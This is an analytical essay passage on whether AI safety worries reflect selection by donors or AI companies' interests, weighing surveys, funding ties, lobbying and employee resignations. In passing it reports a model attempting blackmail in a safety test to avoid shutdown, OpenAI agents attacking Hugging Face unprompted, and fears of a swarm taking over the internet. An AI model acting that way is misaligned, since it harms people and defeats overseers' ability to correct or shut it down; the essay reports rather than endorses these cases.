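Suppose that 1,000 able graduates consider the arguments about AI risk, and 100 of them come away worried. A donor then pays for 100 research posts and fills them with those 100 people. Everyone in the new field sincerely agrees, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from their agreement, because the donor could have filled the posts the same way even if AI were harmless. The useful figure is the share of graduates who became worried, 100 out of 1,000. The other 900 take jobs elsewhere, and most of them never publish a rebuttal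 because nobody pays them to explain why they weren't persuaded.

There is some direct evidence that funders have chosen people in this way. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks." It also said that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Candidates could share those interests without holding a particular opinion about the risks, but few people seek a career in catastrophic risk if they think the risk is negligible.

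One foundation, Coefficient Giving, also has unusual power over who works in the field. Alexander Berger, who runs it, told Smith that organizations like Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support." Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years and approved $160 million for a new organization working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. To decide faster, it now requires active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated the proposal. As a result, a few people's judgment about which projects are promising strongly influences who can stay in the field.

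Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how a shared outlook can then sustain itself. They examined the movement's online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student might read about the danger on a forum, get career advice from people who share the concern, win a prize judged by other members and then take a job at an organization with the same donors. In this setting, moral conviction becomes hard to separate from claims to knowledge.

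But Ahmed and colleagues analyzed practices and didn't measure people's beliefs before and after they joined, so their study can't show how much the culture changed anyone's mind. They also didn't compare AI safety with other young fields. Epidemiologists, too, recruit students who care about disease, teach them shared methods and give each other prizes.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI risk with $225,000 in prizes and invited entries that might change its mind. Both first prizes went to essays that questioned part of the case for worry. One argued from interest rates that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy within 30 years. The other rejected a popular analogy between human evolution and a sudden leap in AI's abilities. The prize money was tiny compared with the foundation's other AI grants, but a funder that wanted only agreement would not have given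 first prize to these essays. Abi Olvera, a longtime member of the effective altruism movement, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that many members, including some who work in AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone.

Selecting people by their opinions can also affect research findings. *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (George Borjas and Nate Breznau, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programs. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. Teams that favored immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, while teams that opposed it tended to find that it reduced support. The teams had analyzed the data in different ways that each seemed reasonable. Other participants judged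 the teams' methods and gave lower scores to teams with strong views on either side.

If a donor had funded only the teams on one side, the published findings would have leaned that way. The same could happen with AI safety experiments, where researchers decide which situations to put a model in and what counts as deception. But in an earlier analysis of the immigration experiment, Breznau and colleagues (2022) found that researchers' prior beliefs explained very little of the variation in results. Most of it came from small decisions that nobody could link to the researchers' opinions. Prior views can therefore shift a field's average without determining what each team finds.

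The selection effect also changes how to interpret individual warnings. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's survival. Goertzel (2026) objected in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruist network before working at either Anthropic or OpenAI. If so, his resignation adds less new evidence than it would if a neutral engineer had become alarmed by what he saw at work. But Coxon reportedly left two months before his company shares were due to vest, so his concern did not depend on the prospect of money.

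### What leaders and other AI researchers believe

One way to look for selection is to compare people in the field with AI researchers whom its donors did not choose. In February 2026 the organizers of a small conference on existential risk, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed the leaders they had invited. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and none was below 5%.

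These people were not a random sample. One AI safety researcher complained that the organizers had chosen guests partly for their shared ideas, pointed them to memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. The organizers accepted that the guests shared an outlook but doubted that the memos had much influence. Coefficient Giving also funds much of the movement's infrastructure, so the event and many of the people there depended on its money.

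AI Impacts, a research group that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, surveys a much broader population, researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. In its 2024 survey of 1,580 of them, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most researchers who publish at these conferences work for universities or technology companies and do not study AI safety.

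The results of the survey's 2023 round depend heavily on the wording and on who replied. AI Impacts offered researchers $50 to take part, and 2,778 of them did, about 15% of those it reached. It randomly assigned them different versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 10% for the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same thing. The second should be no more likely than the first, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so many respondents evidently had no settled number in mind.

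Between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents put the probability at 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. If every researcher who did not reply would have put it lower, the true share would be under 8%. The bias is surely not that extreme, but with a 15% response rate it could still be substantial.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which has also received money from Open Philanthropy, held a tournament in 2022 that included AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Its estimates were much lower:

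| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| AI conference authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

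If donors and organizers selected people who were already worried, that would produce a gap like the one between the first two rows. But the rows differ in other ways. The leaders' question did not mention AI, so their estimates could include pandemics and nuclear war, although one leader thought extinction itself was less than 10% likely. The leaders answered more than two years later, after rapid progress in AI. Their estimates may also be higher because they have spent years on a question that most conference authors have considered only briefly.

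Such a gap can arise without any donor. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, about 72% of those who specialized in religion leaned toward belief in God, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall, probably because believers find the subject more interesting. This selection makes agreement among specialists weaker evidence that God exists, regardless of who funds them, and it makes agreement among AI safety leaders weaker evidence of danger. Measuring how much of the gap comes from selection would require asking young researchers for their estimates before they apply for safety jobs and again several years later, including those who never took such jobs.

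A reader who distrusts the donors could ignore the leaders' estimates and still have the conference authors' answers. Those answers suggest that serious concern is common among AI researchers outside the field the donors built, but they give much less support to a figure as high as 25%. The funding charge therefore does more to weaken the claim that experts think catastrophe is likely than the claim that many think it is a real possibility.

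Open Philanthropy's link to AI Impacts is a reason to check the survey's questions and response rate, but the foundation couldn't easily have determined the answers of thousands of researchers it did not employ. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the tournament that produced the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, one of the figures that skeptics cite most often. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other and hardly changed their views, so the difference between the groups does not seem to come from one side never having heard the other's arguments.

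The leaders' other answers also fit poorly with simple self-interest. They leaned slightly toward having the field spend less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, the problem it is best known for, and they wanted much more work on the danger that people would use AI to seize power. Only 15% put technical safety research among their top priorities for significantly more money, though many of the leaders may have hoped for more money for their own policy work.

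### Worries older than the money

The idea that machines might escape human control is decades older than the grants. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should eventually expect them to take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a fast-acting machine's purpose was the one they really wanted before they set it to work. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines and would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

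The donors did not invent the worry about AI. A few wealthy people supported small organizations working on the problem from the early 2000s. Open Philanthropy became interested about ten years ago, when people found the subject "really weird," as Berger told Smith.

How common the worry was before the money arrived also matters for the timing test. It seems to have been a minority view among people who had looked into the question. In 2009 a panel of leading researchers assembled by the main American association for AI reported overall skepticism about the kind of runaway improvement that Good had described.

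AI Impacts' earlier surveys give a more useful baseline. In 2016, when Open Philanthropy had just begun to make large grants in this area, the median conference author already gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median was still 5% in 2022 and in 2023, although donors had by then spent hundreds of millions of dollars. This suggests that the money did very little to raise alarm among AI researchers in general over those seven years. It may have had more effect on how many people worked full-time on the problem and how often the public heard from them.

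Some prominent researchers became much more worried in 2023. Hinton and Bengio both said that the rapid improvement of language models had changed their minds. Bengio later founded a safety organization with money from several of the movement's donors. Because the donors chose someone who was already worried, their funding doesn't explain Bengio's change of mind, but it helps to explain why people hear more from him than from equally distinguished researchers who aren't worried. These two cases can't show why other researchers changed their minds, since AI systems and safety budgets were both growing quickly.

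### When donors own shares in AI companies

The critics suspect two sources of money, philanthropists and AI companies, but by late 2026 these were becoming partly the same money.

Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led that investment and is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The article objects to the arrangement itself, though it notes that SaferAI's downgrades suggest its ratings are not simply friendly. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works for the company.

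Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 strengthened the connection. The company had pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend roughly $40 billion annually. This projection covers all causes, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety.

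Bass (2026), a critic who posts about AI companies on social media, used these links to make a broader accusation. Bass claims that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares and funds both METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and organizations that publicize AI risk. Bass argues that the warnings get louder as Anthropic grows, whatever the facts, and that METR can't risk harming the company it evaluates. The worry about METR is reasonable if Bass has the finances right. But Bass also calls METR part of "Anthropic's payroll," which doesn't follow even from that account, because the foundation, not Anthropic, decides who gets its money.

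Berger rejects the idea that his organization is the "Anthropic Foundation," but others in the field take seriously the dependence of safety funding on the value of AI companies. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value those companies. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen to safety budgets if AI share prices fell by 80%, and suspects that major donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed.

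The effect on the weight of expert agreement can be large. In the earlier example, three independent outsiders raised the likelihood ratio from 1.5 to nearly 20. If the same 5% suspicion also applies to them, the ratio for all 13 experts is only about 1.2. Because of the connections between donors and companies, a researcher at Anthropic and one with a Coefficient grant should count as less than two independent witnesses, though these connections don't prove that anyone's agreement was bought.

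It is much less clear which conclusion the shares favor. Bass thinks they reward alarm, and Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own interest. But a donor whose wealth is in AI shares could lose a great deal if alarm led governments to halt AI development. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) expects the ties to make the movement too gentle with the companies. If these shares bias anyone's view, they probably favor the conclusion that AI is dangerous but a careful company can build it safely. That bias could explain enthusiasm for safety research at Anthropic better than it explains calls to stop building advanced AI.

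### Safety money in the 2026 elections

The movement's donors and the companies' employees also began to spend heavily on politics. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races by October 14, 2026. One of these groups, Guardrails Alliance, had support from technology workers and had raised $11.7 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Public First, which received $20 million from Anthropic, had just given another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a California politician who has long promoted AI safety laws.

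Donors told Curi they mainly feared the industry's own political spending, which they thought would silence candidates who favored regulation. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruist community, had watched the crypto industry influence candidates in 2024 and did not want AI companies to do the same. The safety donors can't easily complain that money distorts the debate while spending $48 million on it. But campaign money affects which politicians win and what voters hear, and this spending came too late to explain what conference authors told AI Impacts in 2016 and 2023.

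The donations are good evidence that the researchers who made them are sincere. The donors included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund the main group opposing strict regulation and withdrew a second donation partly because of a staff revolt. An employee who pays to elect supporters of tighter rules risks both the donation and the value of any shares in the company. Someone who was only repeating what an employer wanted would be unlikely to do that. But if philanthropists had filled the field with worried people, those people would be sincere too.

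## The claim that AI companies profit from warning about AI

Other critics blame the companies that build AI. The heads of several have said their technology could destroy humanity, and many people assume they have a business reason for saying so. Critics disagree about the reason. Some think the warnings are advertising, because a system that could end the world also sounds powerful enough to be useful to businesses. Others think the warnings distract the public from harm AI is already doing. The most common suspicion is that the companies are seeking regulatory capture, through rules that burden smaller rivals.

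These claims predict different behavior, though people often treat them as one. A company that wants to advertise doesn't need new laws. One that wants to distract the public will resist laws about present harms. One that wants to burden its rivals has to ask for particular laws, which anyone can read to see which companies they would burden.

### Warnings as advertising

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the advertising routine "scare, hype, release." He traces it to 2019, when OpenAI said its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and his co-founder Jack Clark were among the people behind that announcement. OpenAI released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

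David Sacks has similarly complained that Anthropic's warnings coincide with its product releases. In May 2025, for example, the company released a model and disclosed that the model had attempted blackmail during a safety test to avoid being shut down (Fortune, 2025). Sacks also objects to how Anthropic gets such results. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he says that researchers revised the prompt in a blackmail study more than 200 times before the model did what they wanted.

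The timing has an innocent explanation. A company tests a model shortly before releasing it, so the findings come out with the model, just as a drug's list of side effects appears when the drug goes on sale. The Fortune writer called the disclosure transparent and wanted more of it from other companies. Because of the 200 revisions, the study can't show how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use, only that it is capable of blackmail in a contrived situation. Anthropic did say that the behavior occurred in simulations.

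Blackmail by an AI model is also a strange thing for a company to advertise. Customers may be impressed that the model is clever, but few businesses want software that threatens their staff.

The advertising claim fits Claude Mythos better. Anthropic said this model was so good at attacking computer systems that only a few partners could use it at first, which advertised its power to every other customer. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that a model of this class had been ready in February and that the public got it only in June, when its safeguards were ready. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), suggests that Anthropic lost a good part of its lead over rivals by waiting. Nobody outside the company can say whether the publicity was worth more than the lost sales. The warning could be true even if it also served as advertising. The more important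 question is whether Anthropic would have called the model dangerous if it had been harmless, and the partners who tested their defenses with it were in a position to notice.

If warning about AI were a good way to sell it, more AI companies would do it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AI matching human abilities, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker, speaking on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, feeding opposition to new data centers and making business harder for AI companies. Warnings could hurt the industry and still help Anthropic, but anyone who believes both has to explain how Anthropic would escape the damage.

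### Warnings as a distraction

Critics on the left more often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. Nicolas Kayser-Bril makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. When scientists linked smoking to disease in the 1950s, tobacco companies said the evidence was too weak and called for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives do something new by pointing to a much larger future danger.

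Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a change in what politicians talked about. A US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023 Elon Musk and some other executives signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement about extinction. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating its words and praising the industry's voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. He doubts that executives planned this in a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked.

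ChatGPT also appeared between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, and such a sudden advance could have changed what politicians worried about without any help from executives. The European Union still adopted the AI Act in 2024, with rules against discriminatory and manipulative uses of AI and extra duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Fear of catastrophe is probably part of why those duties were added, and a company trying to avoid regulation would not have wanted them.

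The journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks the press's obsession with doomsday hides the fact that American regulators no longer protect the public. His complaint is about what journalists choose to cover, so it could be true even if every executive is sincere.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract ordinary readers from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They published their analysis plans in advance, which made it harder to pick convenient results. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read headlines about its immediate harms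 or its benefits. All participants then rated how worried they were about various risks.

The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern whichever headlines participants had read. If the distraction claim had held in these experiments, worry about immediate harms would have fallen as worry about catastrophe rose.

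This is good evidence about readers' worries shortly after they see a headline, but weaker evidence about parliaments and newspapers, which have limited time and space. A legislator could remain concerned about biased hiring software and still spend the year's only hearing on extinction. To test whether this happens, researchers would need to track hearings, laws and news coverage over several years.

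### Warnings as a route to regulation

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, argued in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that some AI executives supported regulation in the hope of forming a cartel that the government would protect from start-ups and open-source software. He compared them to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition in the United States, and sincere campaigners for AI regulation to the Baptists who demanded it. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

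People who made this claim could point to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license companies that build the most powerful models. Licensing is a classic way to keep competitors out, although Altman said the rules should spare small companies.

The argument became a public quarrel in October 2025, after Clark published an essay saying that companies were growing extremely powerful systems they did not fully understand. On October 14, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

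Clark found the attack "perplexing," according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had set out its differences factually. The company had supported SB 53, a California law that requires developers of advanced AI to disclose how they manage risks and protects whistleblowers. Clark said that Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard but that Congress had failed to produce one. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. Amodei added a week later that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

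The text of SB 53 supports Anthropic's side of this dispute. The law's most demanding parts apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it puts little burden on start-ups. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. OpenAI did not say it could "live with" the law until after it passed.

In August 2026 Sacks repeated the charge and said that any agency for approving AI models would be "a DMV for AI," with long queues. According to Kahn, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors." The proposals he described often exempt companies with little revenue, small training budgets or less capable models.

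Such exemptions answer the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but not the claim that it wants to burden its large rivals. David Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule costs a company less if it already complies. The exemptions also don't answer Ng's point about open-source models. A company that sells access to its model can block a dangerous user, but the developer of a downloadable model can't recall the copies, so a duty to prevent misuse could be much harder for that developer to meet. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for such models.

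The capture claim also has supporters on the left. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) says AI firms use unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Yet companies have often fought the rules lawmakers proposed. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill.

### Calls to slow down before a share listing

The warnings became much stronger in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

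He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Altman and Musk responded favorably. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement between competitors.

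Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public in November. Telling future shareholders that its main product should improve more slowly was unlikely to raise the share price. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, and a leading company can gain if everyone slows down together. Amodei wrote that a coordinated plan would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A company about to list its shares also has a legal reason to mention dangers, because shareholders can sue if it hides a known risk.

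Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, told the companies to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks said they should stop pretending the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel." He also opposed an approval process that would replace companies' liability for harm their products cause.

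The capture claim is most plausible when applied to proposals for a joint slowdown, because an agreement among the leading companies to limit progress would save each of them money and protect its position. But a sincerely frightened executive would ask for the same agreement, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one without making the world any safer. If sincere and cynical executives are about equally likely to propose a joint slowdown, we can't tell from the proposal which kind Amodei is.

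Steps that a company takes alone are more informative. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting outside evaluators, but Karpf doubts they would stay independent. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, he expects them to apply for the engineers' jobs. Judd Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called the proposals relatively toothless and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." A delay would have been strong evidence that safety came first, but going ahead is weaker evidence of cynicism, because Amodei has long argued that a careful company must also succeed commercially.

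### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that all these stories are clearly false. He says that experts outside the companies worry just as much as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb." Alexander has a stake in the question because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may destroy humanity, but his evidence is mostly public.

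Alexander's evidence for outsiders' views is the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave high estimates of AI risk and 72% said AI safety research should have a higher priority. He says most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. He does not compare their answers with those of company employees, so his evidence shows that many outsiders are worried, but not that they are as worried as insiders. His argument needs only the first point, because a marketing plan at Anthropic cannot easily explain the fears of academics who don't work for an AI company.

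Executives' public warnings might still have caused the professor's fear. This is unlikely as a general explanation, because the median estimate in the earlier surveys was no higher in late 2023, after a year of such warnings, than in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

Alexander is wrong to say that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, two of his main witnesses, was affiliated with a major AI company when they began to warn the public in 2023. This is fair for Bengio, a professor in Montreal, but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years and left in May 2023, as Alexander mentions a few lines earlier. Hinton became alarmed while he worked there, and said he left so he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google. An employee who thought such warnings were good for Google's business would have had little reason to leave first, although Hinton was also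 75 and ready to retire.

Amodei offers the strongest evidence that leaders of AI companies worried about AI before they had companies. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, he took part in a debate about how to deal with the danger of superintelligent machines, and a 62-page record of it survives. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI companies might prevent such a race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

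Hedley's presentation is especially useful because it was private. It matches Amodei's later public proposal for companies to cooperate, whereas Exxon's internal documents contradicted what the company's leaders said in public.

Altman's record is more ambiguous. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." By 2023 he was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct, and a 2024 essay he wrote about the future of AI did not mention extinction. In 2026 he backed Amodei's call to slow down. A critic could say that fear helped OpenAI attract staff and donors when it was a small nonprofit and became inconvenient once it had products to sell. Altman may also have changed his mind as the evidence changed. Either way, his warnings softened as OpenAI's sales grew,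 which is the opposite of what the advertising claim predicts.

Early warnings rule out the simplest explanation, that executives invented the danger after they had something to sell. Money may still have influenced how often the executives have spoken since then or which remedies they recommend.

What happened to Anthropic gives some support to Alexander's argument that a plot would be foolish. In *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, Stan (2026) traces the six months from a 19,000-word warning essay by Amodei to what she calls a White House shutdown, when the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. If Anthropic hoped that frightened officials would protect it from competition, it badly misjudged how they would respond.

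But companies do adopt foolish strategies, and a strategy that loses money for a year may become profitable later if it leads to favorable rules. This is the weakest of Alexander's arguments because, unlike the record of what Amodei said in 2013, it depends on guessing what a calculating executive would have expected.

### Sincere people with something to sell

Many critics who have looked closely now accept that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from years of covering companies that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it." But sincerity does not rule out distortion by funding. The heart-drug researchers were sincere too, and their sponsors' money still misled doctors.

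The founders of AI companies were self-selected in a similar way. People who thought AI was extremely powerful and dangerous were among those most eager to build it, either because they wanted to build it safely or because they feared who would build it otherwise. Such founders are likely to believe that the danger is real, that someone will build the technology anyway, and that a careful company should therefore lead. All three beliefs may be true, but together they justify the founders' jobs and fortunes, which gives them a strong motive not to question those beliefs.

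The bias should be strongest on whether the company can handle the danger, because that question leaves a lot to judgment, as does the value of statins for healthy people. Albergotti quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely concerned but thinks the company makes the problem look more solvable than it is. In his view, Anthropic's existence reassures people that building advanced AI is acceptable.

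A leaked bill showed how a sincere warning can accompany a self-serving proposal. In October 2026, about a month after Amodei's essay, Politico published a draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and threatened either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

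Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer. The models' evaluators could certify themselves. The bill would also override several state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had supported a year earlier. Hashim did find the bill better than a rival bill in Congress in some ways, such as its provisions on companies' security.

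Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that the team was still working out whether they could become law. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws.

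The draft bill is good evidence that Anthropic's interests affect its policy proposals, but it fits Sacks's version of the charge poorly. He had accused the company of using fear to win heavy regulation, whereas the bill would have made it harder for the government to act against any leading developer, including Anthropic. Hashim thinks Anthropic wanted to protect itself because the administration had already targeted it.

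Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, suggested a useful check on Anthropic's defenders. He listed things the company had done over the past year, including buying enormous amounts of computing power and changing its safety commitments. If OpenAI had done the same, he said, Anthropic's employees would have called it proof of greed.

### Employees who gave up money

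Some employees have warned about AI against their own financial interest, which makes them opposed-interest sources. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he risked losing about $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the requirement after a public outcry, but the loss he expected when he refused is still evidence of his motives. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Alexander says that Jacob Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and that there are dozens of similar cases.

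These resignations are hard to explain as marketing. Someone repeating the company's line for money would have stayed and kept the shares. Both men also publicly criticized their employers, which counts against the claim that employees believe in the danger only because their employer does.

Giving up money shows that someone is sincere, but he may still be wrong. Both men spent time among people who worried about AI before they joined the companies. In the earlier example, an opposed-interest source still had a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If a recruit arrived worried and would have resigned in alarm whether or not the danger was real, the ratio is 1. His resignation adds evidence only to the extent that something he saw inside the company influenced it. Bode notes that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, which gave him little time to observe the company, though he had worked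 at OpenAI before.

Resigning can also bring rewards, such as public attention or a job at a nonprofit whose donors share the worry. Kokotajlo later started such a nonprofit. These rewards are usually worth less than the shares, but they may matter more to someone who already has enough money.

Counting resignations also gives a one-sided picture. An employee who decides that the danger is exaggerated has no reason to leave and no equally dramatic way to prove he is sincere. He keeps his job and his shares, and the public doesn't hear about him. The departure of dozens of alarmed employees from companies with thousands therefore doesn't show whether most employees are calm or many are worried and staying to help. Departures will also affect what agreement among the remaining employees shows. In October 2026, Bengio advised people to leave the leading AI companies if safety was their priority.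 If enough of them do, the remaining employees will seem less worried even if nobody has changed his mind.

### What is left without the companies

A reader who distrusts the companies can simply ignore everyone who works for one. The 2024 survey still provides most of its evidence after this, but the exact amount depends on how many respondents were company employees. Suppose that exactly half of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, which slightly understates the real figure. Suppose also that every company employee was among them, the least favorable case for the outsiders:

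| Share of respondents who work for companies | Smallest possible share of the others who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 40% | 17% |

The real share among outsiders is almost certainly higher than these minimums, because company employees surely did not all give the same answer. If they answered like everyone else, removing them would leave the share unchanged. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply to the survey, and removing company employees does not correct for that.

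Even without the warnings from AI company employees, there are still Bengio's warnings, Hinton's since he left Google, and the arguments that Turing, Wiener and Good made before any of these companies existed. The claim that catastrophe is a real possibility therefore does not depend on people who work for AI companies.

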